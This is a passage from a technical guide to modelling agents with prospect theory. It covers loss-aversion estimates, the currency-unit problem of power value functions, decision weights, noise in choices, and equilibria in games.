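$$0.5\,(3^{0.88} - 2.25)\,\theta^{0.88} = 0.19\,\theta^{0.88},$$

which rises with every extra share. The agent buys all it can afford. If each share gained only 2, the bracket would be negative and the agent would buy none. The number of shares never affects the sign, so the agent has no reason to buy a moderate amount. A linear agent behaves in the same way. An exponential agent with $a = b = 0.001$ stops at 144 shares, because the possible gain flattens out faster than the possible loss. In a market of power-curve agents, trade sizes therefore come mostly from the limits that the modeller sets on cash, borrowing or orders.

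### The unit problem

The power curve has a further defect when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. A loss of size $x$ then outweighs a gain of the same size by a factor of

$$\frac{\lambda x^{\beta}}{x^{\alpha}} = \lambda x^{\beta - \alpha},$$

which depends on $x$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 2$, the factor is 2 for an amount of 1, 3.17 for 100 and 5.02 for 10,000. Since 100 euros is also 10,000 cents, the same agent is more loss averse if the program counts in cents.

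The choice of currency unit can reverse decisions. Offered a coin toss that would lose 10 euros or win 40, the agent accepts if the program works in euros, because it needs to win only 31.70 euros. If the program works in cents, the agent needs to win the equivalent of 56.40 euros, so it refuses. The unit also changes trade sizes. If each share gains 3 euros or loses 1 with equal probability, the best holding for this agent is about two shares when the program counts in euros and a fiftieth of a share when it counts in cents.

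Running a long simulation in current prices has an effect similar to switching from euros to cents partway through. If prices triple over the run, the agent's loss-aversion factor for the same real loss rises by 12%, so inflation alone makes it more cautious. Agents with high incomes will also be more loss averse than poor ones, only because they deal in larger sums.

The simplest remedy is to set the two exponents equal, which makes the factor equal to $\lambda$ at every size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, found 302 estimates that used the power curve, and in 190 of them the researchers had imposed equal exponents. The other estimates have the unit problem, so their $\lambda$ can be interpreted only with the currency and stakes of the original experiment.

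Another remedy is to divide every gain and loss by an amount in the same currency, such as the agent's annual income, so that the unit cancels. $\lambda$ is then the weight of losing a whole year's income relative to gaining one. With the exponents above, a loss of 1% of income counts only 1.26 times as much as an equal gain. A value of $\lambda$ from an experiment in dollars therefore can't be used unchanged in a model that works in fractions of income.

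*An Index of Loss Aversion* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2005) defines loss aversion as the slope of the curve just below the reference point divided by the slope just above it, a ratio that doesn't depend on the unit of payment. For the exponential curve this ratio is exactly $\lambda$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are, provided the modeller converts $a$ and $b$ along with the currency. For a power curve with unequal exponents, the ratio of slopes at equal distances from zero either approaches zero or grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so the index gives no usable value. A modeller who wants different curvature for gains and losses therefore does better with the exponential form.

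### Where 0.88 and 2.25 came from

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, 12 men and 13 women, none with special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and received 25 dollars regardless of their choices. Citing earlier studies that had compared the two payment methods, Tversky and Kahneman argued that paying participants according to their results made little difference in experiments of this kind.

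On a typical trial, a computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of winning 150 dollars and a 75% chance of winning 50, along with its average value and a list of seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount. A second list of seven, more closely spaced, narrowed the range in which the student switched, and the midpoint of that range served as the gamble's cash value. The students went through 28 gambles with only gains, 28 with only losses, and eight further problems, six of which mixed gains and losses.

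The researchers fitted the value function and decision weights to each student's answers separately and reported the median of each parameter. The median exponents for gains and losses were equal, so the well-known estimates avoid the unit problem, although the method did not require the exponents to be equal. Since $\lambda$ has no effect on a choice that involves only gains or only losses, the estimate of 2.25 must have come from the six mixed problems.

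There are reasons to treat the figures as rough. Students who saw the same gamble in two sessions gave cash values that correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and said they had therefore concentrated on the qualitative pattern. They did obtain essentially the same parameters when they fitted the median answers instead of each student's. But they gave no measure of how much the students differed, and nobody can now calculate one because, according to Imai and colleagues, the data no longer exist. So the 1992 paper does not help a modeller who takes 2.25 as the centre of a population decide how much its agents should vary.

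### Estimates since 1992

In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) gathered the largest collection of later evidence, 607 estimates of $\lambda$ from 150 articles from 1992 to 2017. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The value of 2.25 falls outside that range.

Their method treats each estimate as a noisy measurement of a true value and gives more weight to precise estimates. It also allows the true value to differ from paper to paper, which it does. In the working-paper version, the standard deviation between papers is about 0.74. If the papers follow the skewed, log-normal distribution that fitted best, the typical paper has a $\lambda$ of about 1.8, and nine in ten fall between roughly 1.0 and 3.3. The narrow interval around 1.955 reflects only uncertainty about the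 average, so it is a poor guide to what the next study will find.

Earlier reviews had produced lower averages. In 2014 Neumann and Böckenholt pooled 109 estimates from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices and got 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. In 2018 Walasek and colleagues collected the raw data behind 19 estimates from published experiments on mixed gambles, fitted the same model to all of them, and got 1.31.

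Part of the gap arises because the reviews averaged different statistics. Within any group, a few people have very high estimates, which pull the mean well above the median. Brown and colleagues had both figures for the same group in 85 cases, where the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. The median is therefore the better choice for modeling one typical agent.

The value of $\lambda$ also depends on how it is defined. If a person will risk 100 on a coin toss only when they can win at least 200, the same behaviour gives different values under different assumptions. $\lambda$ is 2 if the value function is a straight line on each side of zero, and $2^{0.88} = 1.84$ if its exponent is 0.88. Adding the 1992 decision weights, which for an even chance are 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, lowers it to 1.71. In the comparison by Brown and colleagues, studies that used Köbberling and Wakker's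 definition gave somewhat higher values, while the assumed shape of the curve made little difference on average. The range of bets offered in a test may also affect the result.

Publication bias may also raise the average, because a study that finds no loss aversion can look like a failure and go unpublished. Working papers in the collection gave values near 1.7, about 0.27 lower than published ones, but only 20 of the 150 papers were unpublished and the difference could be chance. The precise estimates also cluster between 1 and 2, whereas the imprecise ones include many large values and few small ones. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so would the fact that $\lambda$ can't fall below zero, which leaves more room for errors above than below. Brown and colleagues favour the second explanation because the asymmetry appears mainly in studies that reported standard errors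 directly. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the result of Walasek and co-workers, who fitted one model to the raw data from many experiments and got 1.31. Some of the higher average therefore probably comes from the way separate teams analysed their own experiments, although the reanalysis is small and its estimates also varied widely. A single value between 1.7 and 2 is easier to defend than 2.25, and a careful modeller would check that the results also hold at 1.3.

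Imai and colleagues have the broadest evidence on the curve's shape, from about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They left out $\lambda$ because the other review had covered it. Their averages correspond to an exponent of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the typical curve bends much more than the 1992 curve. The method of measurement was the strongest predictor of the result. Lists of sure amounts, like those in the 1992 experiment, gave exponents about 0.25 higher than simple choices between two options, which may partly explain the 1992 exponent of 0.88. About half of the variation in curvature remained unexplained after accounting for method, country, type of reward and the other study characteristics. A later version, *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), again ranks measurement above other study characteristics.

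Using the two exponents, 0.67 and 0.71, in a simulation would bring back the unit problem. They differ by only 0.04, but for an amount of 10,000 that difference raises the loss-to-gain factor by 45%. Gains and losses should have the same exponent.

### Differences between people and between countries

An average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955 suggests that nearly everyone dislikes losses more than they like gains. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three surveys of representative samples of American adults, 3,000 people in all, who earned money according to their choices. One question offered a coin toss to win 10 dollars or lose 12. Although this bet loses money on average, 60% of 1,000 people took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The 87 experts asked to guess both figures were almost exactly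 right about the students but guessed 30% for the public.

Chapman and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each person with a program that chose each question based on the previous answers. The program started from the assumption that $\lambda$ averaged 2.3, so any bias from the starting point worked against their finding that 57% of the main sample had a $\lambda$ below 1. They call this loss tolerance, which is the same as being gain-seeking. Shorter versions of the test gave 47% and 55%. The corresponding shares among students were 32%, 22% and 16%.

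Even in the loss-tolerant group, 89% were risk averse over gains. Among the public as a whole, only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues also tested whether participants accepted possible losses because they were gambling with points that the researchers had just given them. A model in which people behave as though they can't really lose fitted the choices very poorly.

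Loss tolerance also correlates with other traits that a simulated household has. Loss-tolerant people held fewer financial assets, put a larger share of them into the stock market, gambled more and had more often suffered a recent financial shock. People who scored low on a reasoning test were more likely to be loss tolerant. College-educated adults under 35 resembled the students, with 31% loss tolerant, which suggests that decades of experiments on students gave a misleading picture of everyone else.

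Estimates for farmers differ again. Finger, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *A note on European farmers' preferences under cumulative prospect theory*, reviewed 17 studies that used the same three lists of gambles and covered 2,324 farmers in 12 countries. Weighted by sample size, the average exponent was 0.40 and the average $\lambda$ was 1.84. Excluding one Swiss study with a $\lambda$ of 4.35 lowers the average $\lambda$ to 1.71.

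Eleven of the studies repeated a single French experiment from 2014 in other places. Their estimates of $\lambda$ included 1.19 in the Netherlands, 1.35 in Sweden, 1.81 in Poland and 2.16 in Spain. These differences may not justify giving simulated Dutch and Spanish farmers different values, because four studies of French farmers gave 1.37, 1.70, 1.75 and 2.28, a spread nearly as wide. Recruitment, payment and statistical method may account for much of the difference between countries, and Finger and colleagues list all three as possible causes alongside culture and institutions.

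Curvature also varies by region. Imai and colleagues compared regions while holding the studies' other characteristics constant. Exponents were about 0.18 lower in African studies than in European ones, about 0.13 lower in North and South American studies, and close to the European level in Asian studies. Most estimates come from Europe, so the figures for other continents are less certain.

### Why the exponent and λ trade off

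The farmers' $\lambda$ of 1.84 is lower than the students' 2.25, yet an agent with the farmers' parameters is far more cautious. The table shows what several sets of parameters imply, with unweighted probabilities and the same exponent for gains and losses. The second-last column gives the smallest win for which the agent will risk losing 100 on a coin toss. The last column gives the sure sum that the agent values as much as a 50% chance of winning 1,000.

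| Parameters | Exponent | $\lambda$ | Win needed to risk 100 | Sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 0.88 | 2.25 | 251 | 455 |
| 1992 exponent, mean $\lambda$ from Brown and colleagues | 0.88 | 1.955 | 214 | 455 |
| Exponent for gains from Imai and colleagues, same $\lambda$ | 0.67 | 1.955 | 272 | 355 |
| European farmers | 0.40 | 1.84 | 459 | 177 |

An agent accepts the coin toss when the win is at least $\lambda^{1/\alpha}$ times the loss. Lowering the exponent $\alpha$ raises that threshold, as does raising $\lambda$, so the agent's caution depends on both parameters.

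The same relation makes the parameters hard to estimate. Suppose a person is just willing to risk 100 for a win of 250. This tells the researcher only that $2.5^{\alpha} = \lambda$. An exponent of 0.88 with a $\lambda$ of 2.24 fits the answer, and so do 0.67 with 1.85 and 0.40 with 1.44. To tell these apart, the researcher needs separate choices that involve only gains. Those answers are also noisy, and if the noise lowers the estimated exponent, it lowers the estimated $\lambda$ too. Across the farmers' studies, the two parameters have a correlation of 0.41, which could reflect real differences between farmers or estimation error.

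If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, an agent can be loss averse even when $\lambda = 1$, which on its own would suggest no loss aversion. With $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, a loss of 100 counts about 2.5 times as much as a gain of 100.

Fitting each person separately, as Tversky and Kahneman did, makes the problem worse, because a few dozen answers are too few to estimate so many parameters reliably. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, instead propose estimating the individuals and the population together. This hierarchical method assumes that each person's parameters come from a common distribution, estimates the centre and width of that distribution from everyone's answers, and pulls the estimates for a person with erratic answers towards the centre. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter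 Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports significantly more reliable estimates for individuals from a similar approach. Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods*, adds separate noise levels for gains, losses and mixed gambles, and a value function that allows risk seeking in small mixed bets.

### Drawing a population of agents

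A hierarchical estimate is also what a simulation needs, since it describes a whole population, including how the parameters vary together. The program can then draw each agent's exponent and $\lambda$ as a pair. If both have log-normal distributions, which keeps them positive, the program draws two independent standard normal numbers $z_i$ and $u_i$ for agent $i$ and sets

$$\ln \lambda_i = m_\lambda + s_\lambda z_i, \qquad \ln \alpha_i = m_\alpha + s_\alpha\left(r z_i + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,u_i\right).$$

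Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each logarithm, and $r$ is the correlation between the two logarithms. Setting $r = 0$ produces agents with combinations that are rare among real people, such as a nearly straight curve with hardly any loss aversion. The correlation should come from differences between individuals. The 0.41 from the farmers' studies is a poor substitute because it describes differences between studies.

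In the survey by Chapman and colleagues, a third of the main sample had a $\lambda$ below 0.57 and a third had one above 1.23. A log-normal distribution with a median of 0.84 and an $s_\lambda$ of 0.89 matches both cut-offs, and it puts 58% of people below 1, close to the survey's 57%. The spread is wide enough to raise the mean to about 1.25, which implies loss aversion, although most people in this population aren't loss averse. As a check, the same distribution with an exponent of 0.88 has 51% of agents accept a coin toss to win 10 dollars or lose 12. In the survey 60% accepted, so the fit is fair but not exact.

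Samuelson's bet offers an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. An agent with an exponent of 0.88 accepts it if its $\lambda$ is below 1.84. If every agent has the average $\lambda$ of 1.955, nobody accepts, whereas 81% accept if $\lambda$ follows the distribution from the survey. Unless the modeller adds randomness to the agents' decisions, no single value of $\lambda$ can split the population on this bet, because identical agents all make the same choice.

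A spread taken from individual estimates is probably too wide, because it includes measurement error. When Chapman and colleagues retested people about six months later with the shorter version, the two estimates of $\lambda$ correlated at 0.38. If all the change was error, lasting differences make up only about 38% of the variance, and $s_\lambda$ should shrink from 0.89 to about 0.55. If people's attitudes really did change, the wider spread describes the population at any one moment, but an agent shouldn't keep the same $\lambda$ for a simulated lifetime. With the narrower spread, 92% of agents accept the toss to win 200 or lose 100.

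If the simulation includes wealth or education, the program should draw the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ jointly with them. Otherwise it will give too much loss aversion to households with few assets and too little to educated ones. This matters most in a model of who gambles, borrows or buys shares, because the model would then get the behaviour of households with few assets wrong.

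## Turning scores into choices

An option usually has several possible outcomes, so an agent must combine their scores into one number before it can compare options. The 1992 version of the theory, cumulative prospect theory, combines them using decision weights that depend on each outcome's probability and its rank among the other outcomes.

1. Code the outcomes. Subtract the reference point from each possible outcome, which leaves a gain, a loss or zero.
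2. Rank them from worst to best, and keep each one's probability beside it.
3. Compute the decision weights. This takes one weighting function for gains and another for losses:

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}, \qquad w^-(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}.$$

The weight of a gain is $w^+$ applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w^+$ applied to the chance of doing better. The weight of a loss is $w^-$ applied to the chance of doing at least that badly, minus $w^-$ applied to the chance of doing worse.

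4. Add up. Multiply the score $v(x)$ of each outcome by its decision weight and sum the products to get the option's total, $V$.
5. Compare. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every option, including doing nothing.
6. Choose the option with the highest $V$, or draw one at random with probabilities that favour higher values of $V$.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the third step with a die roll. The player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. The calculation with the 1992 parameters is as follows.

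| Roll | Change | Score | Decision weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +6 | 4.84 | 0.239 | 1.155 |
| 4 | +4 | 3.39 | 0.097 | 0.329 |
| 2 | +2 | 1.84 | 0.085 | 0.156 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.25 | 0.105 | −0.235 |
| 3 | −3 | −5.92 | 0.119 | −0.702 |
| 5 | −5 | −9.27 | 0.231 | −2.140 |

The weight for a roll of 4, for example, is $w^+(1/3) - w^+(1/6) = 0.336 - 0.239$. The products sum to −1.44, so the agent refuses to play, although the game pays 50 cents on average. Every face has the same probability, 0.167, but the best and worst results get roughly two to three times the weight of those in between. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1, which the theory allows when an option mixes gains and losses. Loss aversion accounts for most of the negative total, which would still be −1.23 if the agent used the probabilities themselves as weights.

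### What the weights do

If an option has a single gain or a single loss and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, ranking makes no difference, and the decision weight is $w^+(p)$ for a gain or $w^-(p)$ for a loss.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

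Prospect theory overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Combined with the curved value function, this weighting produces four attitudes to risk. In the 1992 experiment, 78% of choices about unlikely gains were risk seeking and 88% of choices about likely gains were risk averse. The pattern reversed for losses, with 80% of choices risk averse when the loss was unlikely and 87% risk seeking when it was likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes.

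With decision weights, the agent also prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, whereas with the value function alone it wrongly chose the gamble. Since $w^+(0.8)$ is 0.61, the gamble's total falls from 1,183 to 898, below the 1,148 for the sure gain. When the amounts are losses, the agent now gambles, as most people did.

Money managers, like students, treat certainty as special. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 of them two choices between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, one option paid 25,000 dollars whatever happened. The other paid 25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and 75,000 if it rose by more than 35. The sure 25,000 was chosen by 68% of the managers. The second choice was identical except that both options paid nothing when the rise was below 30 points, and 77% chose the bet that might pay 75,000.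 An agent that multiplies each outcome's value by its plain probability can't switch like this, because a payment common to both options adds the same amount to each.

### Why the 1979 weights had to change

In the 1979 version, the agent transforms each probability separately, without regard to the prize's rank. Consider a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of 91, 92 and so on up to 100. Under the gain weights above, each prize gets a weight of 0.186, so the weights sum to 1.86 and the lottery scores 103. A sure 100 scores 57.5. The agent would even choose the lottery over a sure 190, although its top prize is 100.

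The lottery is dominated, meaning the alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Kahneman and Tversky handled such cases by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options during editing, which other theorists criticised. The assumption is also awkward in a program, because the modeller has to write the check, and the check doesn't help when the alternative is a sure 150 from a different source that the program never compares with the lottery outcome by outcome.

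Weighting each outcome separately also distorts the value of options with many outcomes, even when nothing is dominated. A simulated trader may face a range of prices that the modeller has divided into equal steps. Ten equally likely gains have a total weight of 1.86 and a hundred have a total weight of 5.5, so a finer grid makes the same share look about three times as attractive. Tversky and Kahneman noted that one could rescale the weights to add up to 1. They preferred to weight cumulative probabilities, an idea they credited to Quiggin and Schmeidler, because it solves both problems. The weights for an option with only gains then sum to $w^+(1) = 1$, so the lottery's value must lie between 91 and 100 however many prizes it has.

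The 1992 version can no longer explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the wording makes the dominance hard to see. This limitation matters little for simulated agents, which read the outcomes from a list.

### A choice about flood insurance

Suppose a household has a 1% chance this year of a flood that would cost it 50,000, so its expected loss is 500. It can buy full insurance. If the household counts the premium $c$ as a loss, the most it will pay is the $c$ at which the two options score the same:

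$$-2.25\,c^{0.88} = -2.25\; w^-(0.01)\; 50{,}000^{0.88}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 50{,}000 \times w^-(0.01)^{1/0.88}.$$

With $w^-(0.01) = 0.0397$, the household pays up to about 1,280. If the modeller leaves out probability weighting and uses 0.01, the limit drops to about 267. The value function alone makes the household reluctant to insure, because diminishing sensitivity shrinks a loss of 50,000 proportionally more than a premium. An insurer must charge at least 500 to break even, so without weighting no such household would buy.

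The 1,280 is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests, because a 1% flood lies outside the range the weighting formula was fitted to describe. Tversky and Kahneman called the formula a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and wrote that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it. In their two questions about losses with a probability of 1%, the median student valued the chance of losing 200 dollars at −3 and the chance of losing 400 at −14, where the formula gives −5 and −10. If those proportions held at 50,000, the household would pay 750 or 1,750, and a household that ignores the risk would pay nothing. The evidence on overweighting at high stakes comes from gambles over gains. In an experiment in Beijing that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people who earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session still valued a 5%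 chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

### Where λ drops out

The loss-aversion coefficient appears on both sides of the insurance equation and cancels. This holds for any choice in which no outcome is a gain. Write the total of an option $A$ as

$$V(A) = \sum_i \pi_i^-\,v(x_i) = -\lambda \sum_i \pi_i^-\,(-x_i)^{\beta} = -\lambda\, D(A),$$

where $\pi_i^-$ is the decision weight of outcome $x_i$ and $D(A)$ is a positive number that doesn't contain $\lambda$. The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ if $-\lambda D(A) > -\lambda D(B)$. Dividing both sides by $-\lambda$ reverses the inequality and leaves $D(A) < D(B)$. A household with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and one with a $\lambda$ of 5 therefore buy exactly the same policies.

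In a choice without noise, $\lambda$ matters only when at least one option is mixed, meaning it can end in either a gain or a loss. If both options contain only gains, $\lambda$ never enters the calculation. If one contains only gains and the other only losses, the option with gains is chosen whatever $\lambda$ is. If both contain only losses, $\lambda$ scales their values equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Varying $\lambda$ in such a model therefore can't explain low insurance sales, because the buyer chooses between a certain loss (the premium) and a possible larger one.

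The result depends on the reference point, however. A household that renews its policy every year may regard the premium as planned spending and measure gains and losses from its wealth after paying. Keeping a policy that costs 1,000 then scores 0. Cancelling becomes a mixed option, with a 99% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing 49,000. With $\lambda = 2.25$ it scores −799, so the household renews, but with any $\lambda$ below about 0.75 it cancels. The renewal decision therefore depends on $\lambda$, which had no influence on the decision to buy. If $\lambda$ varied across households as widely as Chapman and colleagues found among American adults, about 45% would cancel.

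### Adding noise

People don't always choose the option they seem to prefer. When researchers give them the same pair of gambles twice, they make the same choice only about 75% to 85% of the time, according to Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*. The usual way to imitate this is the logit rule. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* applies it to prospect-theory scores, with a sensitivity parameter $\phi$:

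$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi\,[V(A) - V(B)]}}.$$

At $\phi = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\phi$ grows, its probability of picking the higher-scoring option approaches 1. An agent that repeats its choice 80% of the time picks its preferred option about 89% of the time, so $\phi$ times the difference between the scores is about 2. The modeller can therefore start with $\phi$ equal to 2 divided by a typical difference in scores.

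That difference depends on the unit of money. Suppose the insurance costs 1,000 euros and the household counts the premium as a loss. In euros, buying scores −982 and not buying −1,218, so with $\phi = 0.01$ the household has a 91% probability of buying. If the modeller enters amounts in thousands of euros, both scores shrink by a factor of $1{,}000^{0.88} = 437$, and the probability falls to 50.1%, which makes the choice almost random. To restore the original behaviour, the modeller has to multiply $\phi$ by 437.

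The exponent has a similar effect. Olschewski and colleagues consider a gamble that pays 80 or 20 with equal probability. An agent with an exponent of 0.8 values it at about 48, and one with an exponent of 1.2 at about 52. Each agent chooses between the gamble and a sure sum 2 below its own valuation. With $\phi = 1$, the first picks the gamble 68% of the time and the second 99%, although both give up the same amount of money if they choose wrongly. The second agent needs a $\phi$ of 0.15 to choose as erratically as the first.

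Vincent and Stewart (2020), in *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, explain this kind of problem by keeping track of units. They study how people value delayed rewards, but the same reasoning applies here. A score has units of money raised to the power $\alpha$, so $\phi$ must have units of money to the power $-\alpha$ for the two to cancel. Two people with different exponents have values of $\phi$ in different units, and comparing those values is like comparing metres with seconds. A modeller can't convert an average $\phi$ using an average exponent, because the conversion has to be done separately for each person. If a simulation draws each agent's exponent at random but gives every agent the same $\phi$, the agents with higher exponents will look more decisive only because their scores are larger numbers.

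One remedy is to convert each total back into money before applying the logit rule:

$$c = \begin{cases} V^{1/\alpha} & \text{if } V \ge 0 \\ -(-V/\lambda)^{1/\beta} & \text{if } V < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the sure sum that the agent values as much as the option. The unit of $\phi$ is then "per euro", and its meaning no longer depends on the exponent. Olschewski and colleagues compare this conversion to money with three other remedies: squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1, doing the same to the outcomes, and dividing the difference in scores by a measure of how widely the scores vary. Such rescaling made estimates of $\phi$ more accurate but could make estimates of the exponent worse. Unlike converting to money, squeezing the scores or outcomes makes the agent's choice between two options depend on what else is on the list, which is inconvenient in a simulation where the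 list changes every period.

### What noise does to λ

With the logit rule applied directly to scores, $\lambda$ no longer cancels in choices between losses. The probability of choosing $A$ becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi\lambda\,[D(B) - D(A)]}},$$

so $\lambda$ makes the agent more reliable without changing which option it prefers. Only the product $\phi\lambda$ appears. An agent with $\lambda = 2.25$ and $\phi = 0.01$ buys insurance exactly as often as one with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0.0225$, and no amount of insurance data can tell them apart.

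Researchers have overlooked how the loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ affects noisy choices between losses. In *Diminished Value Discrimination in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2019), George, Sheynin and colleagues gave 39 psychiatric patients and 20 healthy people 126 choices between gambles, a third of them with losses only. They state that $\lambda$ cancels when every outcome is negative. That is true without noise, but they used the logit rule with $\phi$ fixed at 1, under which $\lambda$ multiplies every difference in value between two losses. A participant who chose more consistently among losses would therefore tend to get a higher $\lambda$, whether or not losses weighed more heavily on them.

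Choices between gains reveal $\phi$ by itself, so a researcher could divide it out of the product. But this works only if people are equally erratic about gains and losses, because someone who takes more care over losses would appear loss averse. Mixed options give more direct evidence, but the estimate is still fragile. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* reports that when researchers generated choices from known parameters and then tried to recover them, $\lambda$ was hard to recover and was correlated with the exponent for losses. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* calls $\lambda$ the least reliable parameter in the theory.

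Converting totals to money restores the original result. The formula for $c$ divides a negative total by $\lambda$, so for an option with only losses, $\lambda$ cancels before the logit rule is applied. The two ways of adding noise therefore give different answers on whether a more loss-averse household buys flood insurance more predictably. No questionnaire that contains only losses could settle this, so a modeller should choose one method and report which.

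### The 1992 parameters against the 1992 data

With decision weights included, an agent with the standard parameters accepts an even chance of losing 100 only if it can win at least

$$100 \times \left(\frac{2.25 \times 0.454}{0.421}\right)^{1/0.88} \approx 274.$$

Tversky and Kahneman asked their students this question, and the median answer was 202. They asked it for four sizes of loss.

| Possible loss | Median gain the students asked for | Gain the standard agent requires | $\lambda$ that would match the median |
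|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61 | 69 | 2.03 |
| 50 | 101 | 137 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 202 | 274 | 1.72 |
| 150 | 280 | 411 | 1.60 |

The standard agent is too cautious every time, and more so as the stakes grow. The students asked for 2.4 times the smallest loss but only 1.9 times the largest, whereas a power curve with equal exponents gives the same multiple at every size. On two further questions, about how large a prize would make up for a bigger possible loss, the agent's answers are also too high, by almost a fifth.

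Those further questions support a sharp bend at the reference point. In one, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The median student wanted the prize raised by $62 to accept the extra $30 of possible loss. When the experimenters added $70 to all the outcomes, which turned every one into a gain, a rise of $29 was enough. The data therefore fit the shape of the value function, but the published numbers make it too steep for losses.

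Part of the explanation may be that each published parameter is the median of its own list of 25 individual estimates, and a set of medians need not describe any one person. Suppose three people have exponents of 0.88, 1 and 0.6 and loss-aversion coefficients of 1.5, 2.25 and 3, respectively. Ignoring decision weights, they need a win of at least 159, 225 and 624 to risk 100, so the median is 225. An agent with the median exponent of 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ of 2.25 needs 251, but none of the three people has that combination.

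Without the students' individual estimates, we can't check whether this accounts for the whole gap. The formula's fixed multiple must account for some of it, since no single $\lambda$ matches all four answers. A modeller who wants agents to accept the bets that the median student accepted should lower $\lambda$ to about 1.7 and keep the other three parameters. That value is close to the averages from later studies.

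### When payoffs depend on other agents

Two competing shops setting prices, or two drivers approaching a junction, can't list the probabilities of their outcomes without predicting each other's behaviour. The usual approach is to score every payoff with the value function, then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player wants to change theirs alone. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (2025) describes prospect theory in games as still at an early stage, but some results are clear.

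If every player picks a definite action and the others know it, there is no uncertainty, so probability weighting has no effect. *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2018) shows that the equilibria in this case are those of an ordinary game with the scores as payoffs. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, point out that they are also the equilibria of the original game in money. A larger payoff always has a higher score, so replacing profit with prospect-theory scores does not change the best reply to a known action, whatever the reference point or $\lambda$.

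Probability weighting matters once players are unsure what others will do, and it breaks ordinary game theory's assumption that someone indifferent between two actions is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them. Phade and Anantharam give the example of Alice, who scores a 34% chance of 20,000 dollars at 969 and a 17% chance of 30,000 at 932. If she lets a device pick the second gamble one time in 17 and the first otherwise, the mixture scores 1,023, because she overweights the resulting 1% chance of 30,000. But if the device picks the second gamble, she would rather switch to the first.

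The modeller therefore has to decide whether agents can commit to a random device. If they can't, and probabilities only express what each player believes about the others, every finite game has an equilibrium, as Keskin proved in 2016. If they can, there may be none. Phade and Anantharam give an example with two players and two actions each, in which one player weights probabilities and the other doesn't. As the second player becomes more likely to choose one action, the first jumps from never using one of its own actions to using it at least 99.6% of the time. An equilibrium would require the first player to use that action exactly 50% of the time, so the game has none. A program that has these players take turns replying to each other will cycle forever because of their preferences, not because of a bug in the code. The logit rule doesn't raise the question of commitment, because the agent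 chooses randomly but doesn't score its own randomness.

Agents can also learn instead of solving for an equilibrium. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026), agents with the 1992 parameters represent people and repeatedly play simple games against agents that maximise expected reward, which represent AI systems. The learning agents estimate each action's payoffs from experience, then apply the prospect-theory score to those estimates when they choose. In some cases, play was barely distinguishable from that of ordinary agents; other outcomes surprised the researchers.

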